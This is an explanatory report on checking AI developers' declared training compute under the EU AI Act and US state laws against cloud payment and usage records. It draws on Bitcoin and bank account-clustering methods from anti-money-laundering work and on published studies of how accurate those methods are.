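# Checking declared AI training runs against cloud payment and usage records, with methods from anti-money-laundering tracing

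## Training-run declarations and the records that could test them

Several governments regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. In the European Union, a developer must notify the authorities when a model passes a set amount, and the developer supplies the figure. Some of the largest developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which keep their own billing and usage records. An examiner who compared the declaration with those records would face much the same problems as people who trace laundered money through banks and cryptocurrencies, and could borrow some of their methods.

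### Training runs and how regulators measure them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's parameters from data. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Language models are trained in two main stages, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes these stages at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In pretraining, the model learns to compress text, which amounts to learning to predict it. The model then learns through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

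Nearly all of this is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run's training compute is the total number of them. That total doesn't depend on speed, so a thousand chips working for ten days can do the same amount as ten thousand working for one day. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, uses as its reference Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or six days on 10,000 chips. A GPU-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour. Real jobs reach only part of the rated speed, so they take proportionally longer.

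Regulators like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in tests afterwards. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Barnett (2025) names two ways to make a model more capable, more compute and more efficient algorithms. A threshold in FLOP measures only compute, and Barnett warns that continued progress in algorithms may limit what regulation through compute can achieve.

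### The European duty to notify

The main declaration duty in force comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, the extra duties that follow include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

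Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which here does not mean a cloud provider.) The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument. The argument does not dispute the compute figure, only what follows from it.

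The duty to notify can arise before training ends. According to Steptoe's account of the Commission's guidelines, developers plan and allocate their computing in advance, so they should estimate the total before starting a large run and notify if the estimate passes the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% in the estimate. An early notice is therefore a forecast, which usage records can confirm only as computing hours accumulate. If a developer abandons a run halfway, its recorded usage will fall short of the forecast even if the forecast was honest.

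A false figure in a notice is probably a smaller concern than a missing notice. A developer that has notified already has the duties that come with a systemic-risk model, so under this rule it gains little by understating the figure, and not notifying at all is more tempting. Under Article 52, if the Commission becomes aware of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model as one. Apart from alerts by a scientific panel, the Article doesn't specify how the Commission would find out. An examiner with cloud records would therefore spend much of the time working in the reverse order of an ordinary audit, starting with heavy users of computing and checking which of them should have sent a notice.

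Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers, which it lists as requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office, the unit in charge, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

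### The revoked US duty and the state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required US companies to report to the federal government on models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a second part of the order, under which cloud providers were to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The government would then have received reports from the seller of the computing as well as from the developer.

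California's SB 53, the best known of the state laws that followed, keeps the figure of 10²⁶. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the count covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone testing the count against bills would therefore have to add up work that may have been done months apart.

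California, though, requires a transparency report rather than a declaration of the training run. A company that has trained or begun training a frontier model must publish the report at or before the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly found in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, and neither the report nor the framework has to state a FLOP figure. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

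Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, uses that phrase for California's approach, in which companies disclose information and government bodies have the power to verify it. Verification of compute is still limited. However, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the law's definitions each year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model meets them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the department takes that question seriously, it will need evidence from outside the developer, and billing records are an obvious candidate.

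### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarises his statement. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone may miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan's article of the same day makes the same disclosure.

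The statement's scope depends on the word "most". In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so Anthropic has not reached it by leaving out those stages. A commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the line. That would be consistent with EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), in which Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. He objects that the proposed cutoff, a hundred times lower, would burden smaller developers.

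Anthropic had already said something similar in early 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It said future models would be much bigger, but many evidently stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

A duty to declare training runs at 10²⁶ would exempt most of one leading company's models, leaving a payment-based check with no declarations to test for them. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but the examiner would then have to look for purchases a tenth the size, among more companies with large cloud bills. McCandlish's figure is also self-reported, and outsiders cannot confirm it. Developers usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. The cloud partners of Anthropic and OpenAI do hold relevant evidence, since they own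 virtually all of the computing capacity the two companies use, according to Epoch AI.

### Anti-money-laundering work

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Governments fight it largely through the businesses that handle the money. Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent for their scheme the international standards, which require financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and act to prevent illicit flows. Banks also watch for unusual patterns and report them, and investigators combine those reports with records from other sources.

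The duty to verify identity is called know-your-customer, or KYC. A bank that opens an account for a company must confirm that the company exists and find out what it does and who owns or controls it. Ownership and control matter most for tracing, because one person can be behind many companies.

Structuring is the classic way to avoid a reporting threshold. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000. Somebody with $45,000 in cash can try to avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000 at different branches over a few weeks. This is a crime under US law even if the money was obtained legally. A bank can detect it by adding the deposits together, but only if it recognises that one person made them all. If the deposits go into five accounts under five names, the bank must first work out that the names are connected.

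A developer could try the same with computing by splitting or disguising a job so that no part of it meets a regulatory threshold. The European duty applies to a model's cumulative compute, so splitting the job would make the total harder to see but would not remove the duty.

### Public and private ledgers

A ledger is any ordered record of payments. Much of the published research on tracing uses the ledger of Bitcoin, a public blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of the same list of transactions, and anybody can download all of it. The entries show amounts moving between addresses instead of named people. An address is a string of characters that a user can create at will without identification. An investigator can therefore see every payment made in the system but has to infer who made it.

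A bank has a name and identity documents for each account, but its records are private, and an outsider needs consent or legal authority to read them. Each bank also holds records of only its own part of the trail. When money moves to another institution, the next step is in that institution's records.

A cloud provider's billing system resembles the bank's ledger in both respects, but its identity data is weaker. Egan and Heim (2023) found in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. Unlike a bank, however, a cloud provider can measure what the money bought. Heim and colleagues note that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough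 to tell a large training job from other work and to estimate its compute. It would not show what data the developer trained on, which would take direct access to the customer's code and data.

These differences limit which methods carry over from finance. Bitcoin tracing relies on seeing every transaction, so methods like it are less effective when the examiner has records from only two of ten providers. Methods that use names and bank details may work better on cloud accounts than on Bitcoin addresses.

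### The proposed check

The proposal to use cloud records in this way goes back to two papers. Egan and Heim applied KYC, a banking practice, to computing. They argued that the US government should require providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases. They wanted the threshold set in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers, who would keep records, verify customers' compliance, secure their own infrastructure and sometimes enforce rules. For example, a provider could confirm that a customer had met a reporting requirement that applies above a compute threshold. They doubted that regulators could depend on self-reporting, because developers have growing incentives to obscure results. Payment tracing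 would add ways to deal with a buyer who appears under several names.

The full check is still a proposal. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it on a real declaration, and the accuracy figures for its tracing methods come from finance.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log all the computing it uses, in GPU-hours, and to open the log to audit. They concede that the basic version would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. Cloud bills would supplement the developer's own log with records from a seller that has a commercial reason to count every hour. But Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI firms have exclusive partnerships with their providers or run their own data centres, so the seller is not always independent of the developer.

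In order, the check would go as follows:

1. The examiner obtains customer, payment and usage records from cloud providers, a step on which a US rule of November 2026 about remote access to AI chips has some bearing.
2. The examiner groups the accounts that probably belong to one buyer, meaning the person or organisation that controls them, whatever names they carry.
3. The examiner converts the buyer's GPU-hours, or the payments where hours are missing, into a range of possible training compute.
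4. The examiner compares that range with the declaration, or with the lack of one.
5. If the two do not fit, the examiner decides whether to ask the developer for an explanation, open a formal inquiry, or go back and ask whether the accounts belonged together in the first place.

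## How financial investigators group accounts under one owner

Before an examiner can add up a buyer's usage, someone has to decide which accounts belong to the buyer. Researchers have studied a similar problem on Bitcoin for more than a decade, and because the ledger is public, they have published their methods and some of their errors. They call the task clustering, which means sorting addresses into groups that each probably belong to one owner. A false merge puts addresses from two owners in one cluster, and a missed link splits one owner's addresses between clusters. Rules that reduce one error usually increase the other.

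### The common-input rule

A Bitcoin address holds separate payments rather than a single balance like a bank account's, and its user must spend each payment whole. Suppose a user has received 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.4 at address B, and owes somebody 0.6. Neither payment is enough, so her wallet (the software that manages her addresses) uses both in one transaction. A and B are the inputs of that transaction, and the addresses that receive the money are its outputs. The wallet must add a digital signature for each input, which it can make only with that address's private key, a secret number that works rather like a password.

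The common-input rule assumes that all addresses funding the same transaction have one owner. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), considered this "quite safe", since strangers funding a transaction together would have to reveal their private keys to each other. Using this rule alone, they estimated that the 12.1 million addresses then on the Bitcoin ledger belonged to at most 6.6 million users.

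The joins also chain. Take four addresses, A to D, each of which starts as its own cluster:

1. One transaction spends from A and B. The clusters are now {A, B}, {C} and {D}.
2. Another spends from B and C, which leaves {A, B, C} and {D}.
3. A third spends from D alone, and nothing changes.

A and C never appear in the same transaction, but B connects them. D may well belong to the same person, and if so, the rule has missed a link.

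The usual algorithm for clustering addresses is union-find, which gives each cluster one representative address. For every transaction, the program looks up the representative of each input and, if they differ, merges the clusters under one of them. This is fast enough for a ledger with hundreds of millions of transactions, but it can only merge clusters, not split them. If a link turns out to be false, the analyst has to rebuild the clusters without it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) knew of no published rule for splitting a cluster.

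A cluster becomes useful once investigators know who owns one of its addresses, because they can then attribute the rest to the same owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues identified the owners of 1,070 addresses by making 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. Their final clusters, which also relied on a riskier rule for identifying the address that receives a payment's change, let them attribute more than 1.8 million addresses. If a cluster wrongly combined addresses from different owners, this method would attribute some of them to the wrong owner.

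The name identifies whoever controls the address, who may not own the money. An exchange holds coins for thousands of customers and makes the payments itself, so Meiklejohn and colleagues treat the exchange as the controller. A company that resells cloud computing would look similar.

### False merges and how they spread

In a CoinJoin, several strangers build one transaction together so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. Each signs only for their own input and nobody reveals a key, so the argument for the common-input rule fails.

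Suppose the owner of A, B and C takes part in a CoinJoin using C, and a stranger with 400 addresses takes part using one of them. Union-find now produces one cluster of 403 addresses. Whenever either person later spends from an address in the cluster together with a new one, the new address joins the cluster. If the stranger has been in another CoinJoin, the addresses of its other participants are in the cluster too.

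Most attempts to adapt to CoinJoins have focused on detecting and avoiding them, according to *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025). Analysts look for signs such as many inputs and several outputs of the same size, and exclude those transactions before clustering. They have to judge how broadly to define a CoinJoin. *Quality over Quantity* (Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) counts any transaction with more than one distinct address on each side, which covers 163 million of the 1.15 billion transactions in its data. That definition may suit a study of mixing, but it also includes ordinary payments from two addresses with change, so an analyst who excluded every transaction that fits it would lose a lot of good evidence.

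False merges can also happen without CoinJoin. For a time, the exchange Mt. Gox let customers import private keys from their own wallets, which gave the exchange those keys. Harrigan and Fretter found that the Mt. Gox cluster had grown to more than 10 million addresses. They also found that large clusters usually grow by absorbing one or a few small ones and rarely merge with each other. Of the 0.01% of transactions that caused the biggest jumps in cluster size during Mt. Gox's lifetime, most involved the Mt. Gox cluster. An analyst can therefore treat a merger of two large clusters as a warning sign and hold it back until somebody has reviewed it.

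### Change-address rules

In the example above, the user put in 0.7 bitcoin to pay 0.6. The remaining 0.1, less a fee, comes back to her as change, usually at a new address that her wallet creates. An analyst who can tell which output is the change can add that address to the user's cluster, even though it hasn't yet been used to sign anything. Bitcoin doesn't label change, so the analyst has to guess from the habits of people and wallets. For example, people often pay round amounts, which makes the change the less round of the two outputs.

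Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how well such guesses work. They collected 35 million two-output transactions in which they could tell which output was the change, because the user later spent it together with coins from one of their known addresses. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of these transactions in which a rule picked the change, and the false positive rate is the share in which it picked the payment. The rule gave no answer for the rest. The last column is calculated from the other two.

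| Rule | Output it picks as change | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of ten (n = 2) | The one with the less round amount | 0.467 | 0.012 | 97% |
| Optimal change | One smaller than any of the inputs | 0.306 | 0.026 | 92% |
| Address type | The one with the same address format as the inputs | 0.237 | 0.031 | 88% |
| Locktime | The one whose later spending uses the same time-lock setting | 0.307 | 0.003 | 99% |
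| Output count | The one whose later spending has the same number of outputs | 0.283 | 0.129 | 69% |

In the power-of-ten rule, n is the number of trailing zeros an amount needs to count as round. Raising n from two to seven cuts the false positive rate to 0.001, but it also cuts the true positive rate to 0.107. All of these figures are calculated as if the common-input rule were correct. Möser and Narayanan acknowledge that the figures may also be biased towards wallets that reuse and combine addresses.

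Change rules are riskier than the common-input rule partly because users' habits differ. One popular change rule treats an output as change if its address is the only one in the transaction that has never appeared before. The criminals behind the Locky ransomware created a new address for each victim. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering*, point out that the new address in these payments belongs to the criminals. The rule would put the criminals' address in the victim's cluster.

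The other reason is that a very low error rate can still ruin the result. Meiklejohn and colleagues first estimated that they had mislabelled 13% of their change addresses, because those addresses should have been single-use but had received money again. Many of these cases were harmless payouts from a betting site. Setting those aside and waiting a week before labelling addresses brought the estimate down to 0.17%, but the rule still put Mt. Gox, the payment firm BitPay and the drug market Silk Road in one cluster of 1.6 million addresses. They trusted the rule only after making further exclusions and removing some links by hand.

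Möser and Narayanan had the same problem with a much better method. They combined 26 rules in a random forest, a machine-learning model that pools the votes of many decision trees. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, it found 82% of the change outputs, compared with about 39% for a simple vote among the rules. They then applied it to about 300 million transactions, using a stricter setting with a false positive rate of 0.044%. If that rate held, about 130,000 links would be wrong. This produced one cluster of 224 million addresses, which contained 113 of the 273 services whose identity they knew.

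They fixed this by recording payments as well as change. When the model gives a very high probability that an output is a payment, union-find cannot merge the payer's cluster with the payee's, even if later transactions link them. This left only seven wrong merges among the known services. An examiner with a few thousand cloud accounts would make far fewer merges, but one false link between two large buyers would still combine their totals.

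Transactions still waiting to enter the ledger provide better evidence of which output is change. A user whose payment is stuck can resubmit it with a higher fee. The payee is still owed the same amount and the higher fee comes out of the change, so the output that shrinks between the two versions is the change. Wang and colleagues collected waiting transactions for eight months in 2022 and used this rule and two others to reduce the number of clusters by a further 9.8%. They had too little labelled data to measure how many of these joins were correct, and the reduction alone does not show that the clusters became more accurate.

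### Peel chains

A peel chain is a series of change links. Somebody starts with a large sum, pays out a small part, and receives the rest at a new address, then repeats the process from there, sometimes thousands of times. Thieves have moved stolen bitcoins this way, but the pattern is also common in lawful business. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how a mining pool, a group that earns new bitcoins jointly, might start with a reward of 25 bitcoins and pay 0.1 to one member at a time.

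If one sender made all the payments in a peel chain, all the change addresses along it belong in one cluster. The repeated pattern makes this more convincing than a single guess about change. Wang and colleagues summarise a rule that George Kappos and co-authors published in 2022, which accepts an output as change only if the transaction that creates it and the transaction that later spends it are part of the same peel chain.

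Kappos and his co-authors use peel chains both to validate clusters and to extend them. A chain that runs through addresses already joined by the common-input rule adds a second, fairly different kind of evidence for the cluster. If the chain continues to an address outside the cluster, the analyst has a reason to add that address. This can go wrong when the chain changes owner, for instance if the sender hands the whole remainder to somebody who then makes small payments of their own. Wang and colleagues tried a peel-chain rule on waiting transactions and decided that it needed more labelled data because it could produce false positives.

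### Matching bank customers

A bank starts by matching names, but a name can be false or belong to someone standing in for the real owner. Investigators therefore compare the other details on file. Two accounts may share a home address, phone number or login device. Two companies may share a director or a beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

Some of these matches are much stronger evidence of common ownership than others. Statisticians typically weigh them using record linkage, a method Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised in 1969. If *m* is the share of same-owner pairs that agree on some detail, and *u* is the share of unrelated pairs that do, then a match on that detail multiplies the odds of common ownership by *m*/*u*.

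In an example with invented numbers, the odds that two random accounts at a large bank share an owner are one to a million. Half of same-owner pairs have the same registered address, but so does one unrelated pair in 1,000, because some agents register many companies at one office. An address match therefore multiplies the odds by 500, to only one to 2,000. If 60% of same-owner pairs share a login device and only one unrelated pair in 100,000 does, a device match multiplies the odds by another 60,000, to 30 to 1 in favour of a single owner.

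That calculation assumes that the two matches are independent, but often they aren't. An accountant may manage forty small, unrelated firms from one laptop and register them all at her own office, so that they match on both details. A CoinJoin makes unrelated Bitcoin addresses look linked in a similar way. Nominee directors, who sit on the boards of many companies for a fee, also create false matches. Links between customers chain just as links between Bitcoin addresses do, so a bank that joined accounts on any single match would soon put many unrelated customers in the same cluster. To prevent this, it can ignore details that too many customers share, or require several matches of different kinds. These checks will still miss front companies that each have their own address, telephone and director, unless the movements of money connect them.

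Grouping matters most for detecting structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report. US banks must treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the same person is behind them and the total passes $10,000 in a business day. Deposits spread over a few weeks can stay under that daily limit, so banks also add up deposits over longer periods and look for repeated amounts just under the limit. A bank can miss the pattern if it fails to link the depositor's accounts. It can also mistake two honest shops that each deposit $6,000 for one customer avoiding a report if it has grouped them because they use the same accountant.

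Guidance issued in 2012 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate customers, even if one person owns them both. Evidence against the presumption includes the businesses sharing employees and premises, or one business repeatedly paying the other's expenses. Bank records are private, so there are far fewer public measurements of this kind of matching than of Bitcoin clustering.

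### Machine learning on transaction graphs

Each of these rules uses a single transaction, chain or shared detail. Machine learning can also use the wider pattern of payments. A transaction graph has a point for every address or account and a line for every transfer between them. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each point from the activity of that point and its neighbours. Addresses with similar activity and the same transaction partners tend to get similar lists.

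In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026) use a graph neural network to find suspicious merges. They trained it to give similar lists of numbers to addresses that the ordinary rules had put in the same cluster, and different lists to the rest. Then they rebuilt each cluster, joining the most similar addresses first. They flagged a join as a possible false merge, and split the cluster there, if the two parts came together only at the end and were still very different.

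They tested this on pairs of addresses with known owners. The ordinary rules falsely merged 22.7% of all tested pairs and missed the link in 15.8%. After the splits, false merges fell to 8.8% and missed links rose to 25.5%. False merges fell from about 55% to 21% of different-owner pairs, while missed links rose from 27% to 44% of same-owner pairs. The pairs came from 500 transactions that each involved at least two labelled addresses, so these rates don't describe Bitcoin as a whole. Because the splits lost so many true links, the flags are probably more useful as a list of joins for a person to review than as automatic corrections.

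The network also failed to separate most participants in CoinJoins. Ordinary rules without a CoinJoin filter separated none of the participants in 500 of these transactions, and using the network to split the clusters separated only 14% of the pairs. The network had learned from the rules' clusters that close neighbours in the graph usually belong together, and participants in a CoinJoin are close neighbours. When Schnoering and colleagues added known CoinJoins to the training data, the share of pairs separated rose to 51.5%.

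### Acts that are costly without common control

The better rules for grouping accounts all rely on an act that would be costly for people who don't share control. Giving a stranger a private key lets the stranger take the money. Sending a stranger the change from a payment means losing that money, and a business that keeps paying an unrelated firm's bills is giving its income away. A shared company address is weak evidence because registering a company at the same office as a thousand others costs very little.

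A grouping rule can become easier to defeat over time. The common-input rule assumes that one owner controls all of a transaction's inputs. It became less reliable when CoinJoin software made it easy to sign a transaction together with strangers, which had once been impractical, although the ledger itself had not changed. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) still describes both this rule and the rules for identifying change outputs as probabilistic and prone to error.

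Change rules have a further weakness. Senders would lose money by giving their change away, but the analyst can't see who receives it. He has to infer this from signs such as a new address or an uneven amount, which a sender can easily alter. Smolenkova and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they trained models to detect illicit transactions. They first linked addresses that use the same public key, the published counterpart of a private key, which raised one model's score from 0.807 to 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding common-input clusters raised it to 0.839, but adding clusters from a change rule then lowered it to 0.836. The differences are small, but the change rule didn't help any of their main models, which they attribute to criminals avoiding the habits it depends on.

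An investigator considering a new rule for grouping accounts of any kind can ask how easily two strangers could produce the same evidence, by accident or on purpose. The easier this is, the more false merges the rule is likely to produce. Similarly, the more easily a single owner can avoid leaving the evidence, the more links the rule is likely to miss.

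## How often the grouping has proved right

The Bitcoin ledger doesn't name owners, so checking a cluster requires a list of addresses from somebody who knows whose they are. Such lists are scarce, and *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently put a precise error rate on any clustering rule, which makes the results harder to defend in court. But researchers have obtained a few lists, mostly through software flaws, police seizures and reporting laws.

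### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of addresses in a cluster that belong to the owner, and false merges lower it. Recall is the share of the owner's addresses that the cluster contains, and missed links lower it. Suppose a shop has ten addresses and an analyst attributes eight addresses to it, of which six are the shop's and two are a stranger's. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6.

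Some researchers count pairs of addresses instead. The shop's ten addresses make 45 pairs. The six that the analyst grouped make 15, so if each of the other four is in its own cluster, pair recall is 15/45, or 0.33. Counting pairs also gives large owners far more weight. A company with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 pairs, about 11,000 times as many as the shop.

An early test of the common-input rule measured recall. In 2015 Jonas Nick used a flaw in a piece of Bitcoin software to learn which addresses belonged to each of 37,585 wallets. According to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), the rule alone could link 69.34% of addresses on average. That is a good result for such a simple rule, but recall doesn't measure how many of other people's addresses the rule would have wrongly added.

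### Chainalysis and three seized services

Police and banks often buy their clusters from specialist firms, the largest of which is Chainalysis. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with data from three criminal services that police had seized: BestMixer, which mixed customers' bitcoins to hide their origin, and two dark-web markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market.

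The researchers first interviewed law enforcement professionals about how they trace cryptocurrency, then chose three measures that suited that work: address overlap, money flows and address roles. Address overlap compares the service's own addresses with those in Chainalysis's cluster. The other two measures appear to account for some addresses being more important than others, since one may have handled most of a market's income and another a single deposit.

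Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives rounded figures for each service:

| Service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

The "accuracy" here is therefore a form of recall. Lubbertsen and colleagues call the attributions a reliable lower bound, meaning that an investigator can trust nearly everything in the cluster but should expect the service to be larger than the cluster. Fortune (2024) reported that a US judge who admitted Chainalysis evidence in the Bitcoin Fog case called the software "if anything, conservative".

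Marrinan takes the false positive figures to mean that at least 99.85% of what was in the tool was correct, which would make them a measure of precision. In statistics, however, a false positive rate is usually the share of non-members that a test wrongly includes. On a ledger with 100 million addresses, a rate of 0.1% in that sense would wrongly add about 100,000 addresses to the cluster. Anyone who quotes an error rate for grouping accounts should therefore say what it is a share of.

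The figure for BestMixer is probably low partly because its business was to make money hard to trace. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that high coverage depends on attributing certain key addresses. This makes sense for any method that chains links together, because missing an address that has dealt with thousands of others can leave many of them out of the cluster. Coverage also changed over time, so a vendor's answer about a service may depend on when the investigator asks.

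The researchers then added data from a second vendor, and the comparison showed that the results are hard to generalise. The error rates measured for Chainalysis may not hold for a competitor's product, or for Chainalysis on a fourth service.

Critics argue that even these results are too favourable. MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), whose writers had contributed to a court brief questioning Chainalysis's tools, points out that police seized the three services long ago and that tracing firms already knew about them. The firms may have built their methods partly on the same data. This is a fair objection to the low rate of false positives, but it matters less for the missed addresses, because a firm that had simply copied BestMixer's address list would not have missed three-quarters of it. If prior knowledge did help, coverage of an unfamiliar service would probably be worse.

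The critics also tested the common-input rule themselves. They took transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, rewrote them as Bitcoin CoinJoins and applied the rule. It wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses and missed at least 18% of the true members in every pool, and in four pools both rates were above 50%. The critics concede that this was a "particularly brutal" test. CoinJoins break the rule's basic assumption, and analysts normally try to remove them before clustering. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the rule performs on ordinary payments. But MEXC's article also points out that an investigator may have no way to tell beforehand whether the rule suits an unknown service.

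### Addresses that companies had to report

Lawful companies can provide better address lists than seized servers if the law requires it. In Austria, exchanges and other crypto-asset service providers must report every blockchain address they control to the authorities (Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues, 2026, *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*). In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) used lists that European providers had submitted under similar requirements. They applied the common-input rule, which they call the multi-input heuristic, and scored the clusters on nine measures.

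The rule looked strong when tested only on the reported addresses. It never put two reported services in the same cluster, and pair recall was 0.71. On the full clusters, which included addresses that no service had reported, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. The rule failed almost completely for some services.

An invented example shows how the same clusters can give such different results. Suppose an exchange reports 1,000 addresses and nine other services report ten each. The rule puts 845 of the exchange's addresses in one cluster and finds no other links.

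1. The 845 addresses make 356,590 pairs, out of 499,500 for the whole exchange.
2. The nine small services have 405 pairs between them, and the rule has found none of these.
3. Pair recall is 356,590 divided by 499,905, or 0.71, even though the rule has failed for nine services out of ten.
4. The exchange's cluster also contains 1,500 addresses that nobody reported. A test restricted to reported addresses discards these before scoring, and so finds no false merges.
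5. The full cluster has 2,345 addresses, of which 845 are known to be the exchange's. Its precision is 0.36.

Both effects appeared in the real data. Müller and colleagues say that one large service drove the pair recall of 0.71, and that the restricted score left out unlabelled addresses in the full clusters. They conclude that the rule often recovers only part of a service or places it inside a larger cluster.

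The unlabelled addresses may not all be mistakes. If a provider left some of its own addresses off its report, the rule was right to include them and the true precision is higher than 0.36. Saggese and colleagues caution that the coverage of their Austrian data depends on how accurately and completely the providers reported.

The absence of merged services is also only limited evidence that the grouping avoids false merges. The Austrian registry covers only 12 providers, and Saggese and colleagues counted $5.8 million in direct transfers between them, compared with roughly $30 billion to and from everybody else. If Müller and colleagues' providers also had few dealings with each other, a false merge would be much more likely to involve an outsider, and the restricted score would leave it out.

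### Why the two studies differ

The recall figures in the two studies are compatible, since 0.44 is well within the range of 0.25 to 0.95 for the seized services. The precision figures seem to conflict. Chainalysis's clusters contained almost no false positives, while Müller and colleagues' precision score implies that nearly two-thirds of the addresses in their full clusters did not match the service.

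The difference in precision is probably due mainly to curation. Müller and colleagues tested a single rule with nothing to correct its errors, while Lubbertsen and colleagues tested a commercial product that combines clustering rules with labels for known addresses, and whose maker can leave out doubtful links. Marrinan says the leading firms aim for at least 99% accuracy because their main customers are law enforcement agencies, which have to prove their cases, and that this strictness is why the firms miss so many addresses.

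The owners also differed. Lubbertsen and colleagues studied two criminal markets and a mixer, while Müller and colleagues studied lawful companies that report to a regulator. Criminals may be hard to cluster because they are hiding, but a lawful company can also be hard to cluster if it spreads its money over many separate wallets for security. Wall Street Market was easier to cluster with Chainalysis than some of the lawful services were with the common-input rule.

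The measures also differed. A false positive in the seized data was an address that Chainalysis had wrongly attributed to a service. An unmatched address in the reported data may belong to someone else, or to the provider itself if its report was incomplete. Running the bare rule on the seized services, and Chainalysis's product on the reported addresses, would help to separate these explanations.

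### Owners' habits

Harrigan and Fretter found two main reasons why the common-input rule works as well as it does. Many people reuse addresses, which connects transactions that would otherwise have nothing in common. Their wallets also often combine addresses in a payment when this is avoidable. A careful owner can change both habits.

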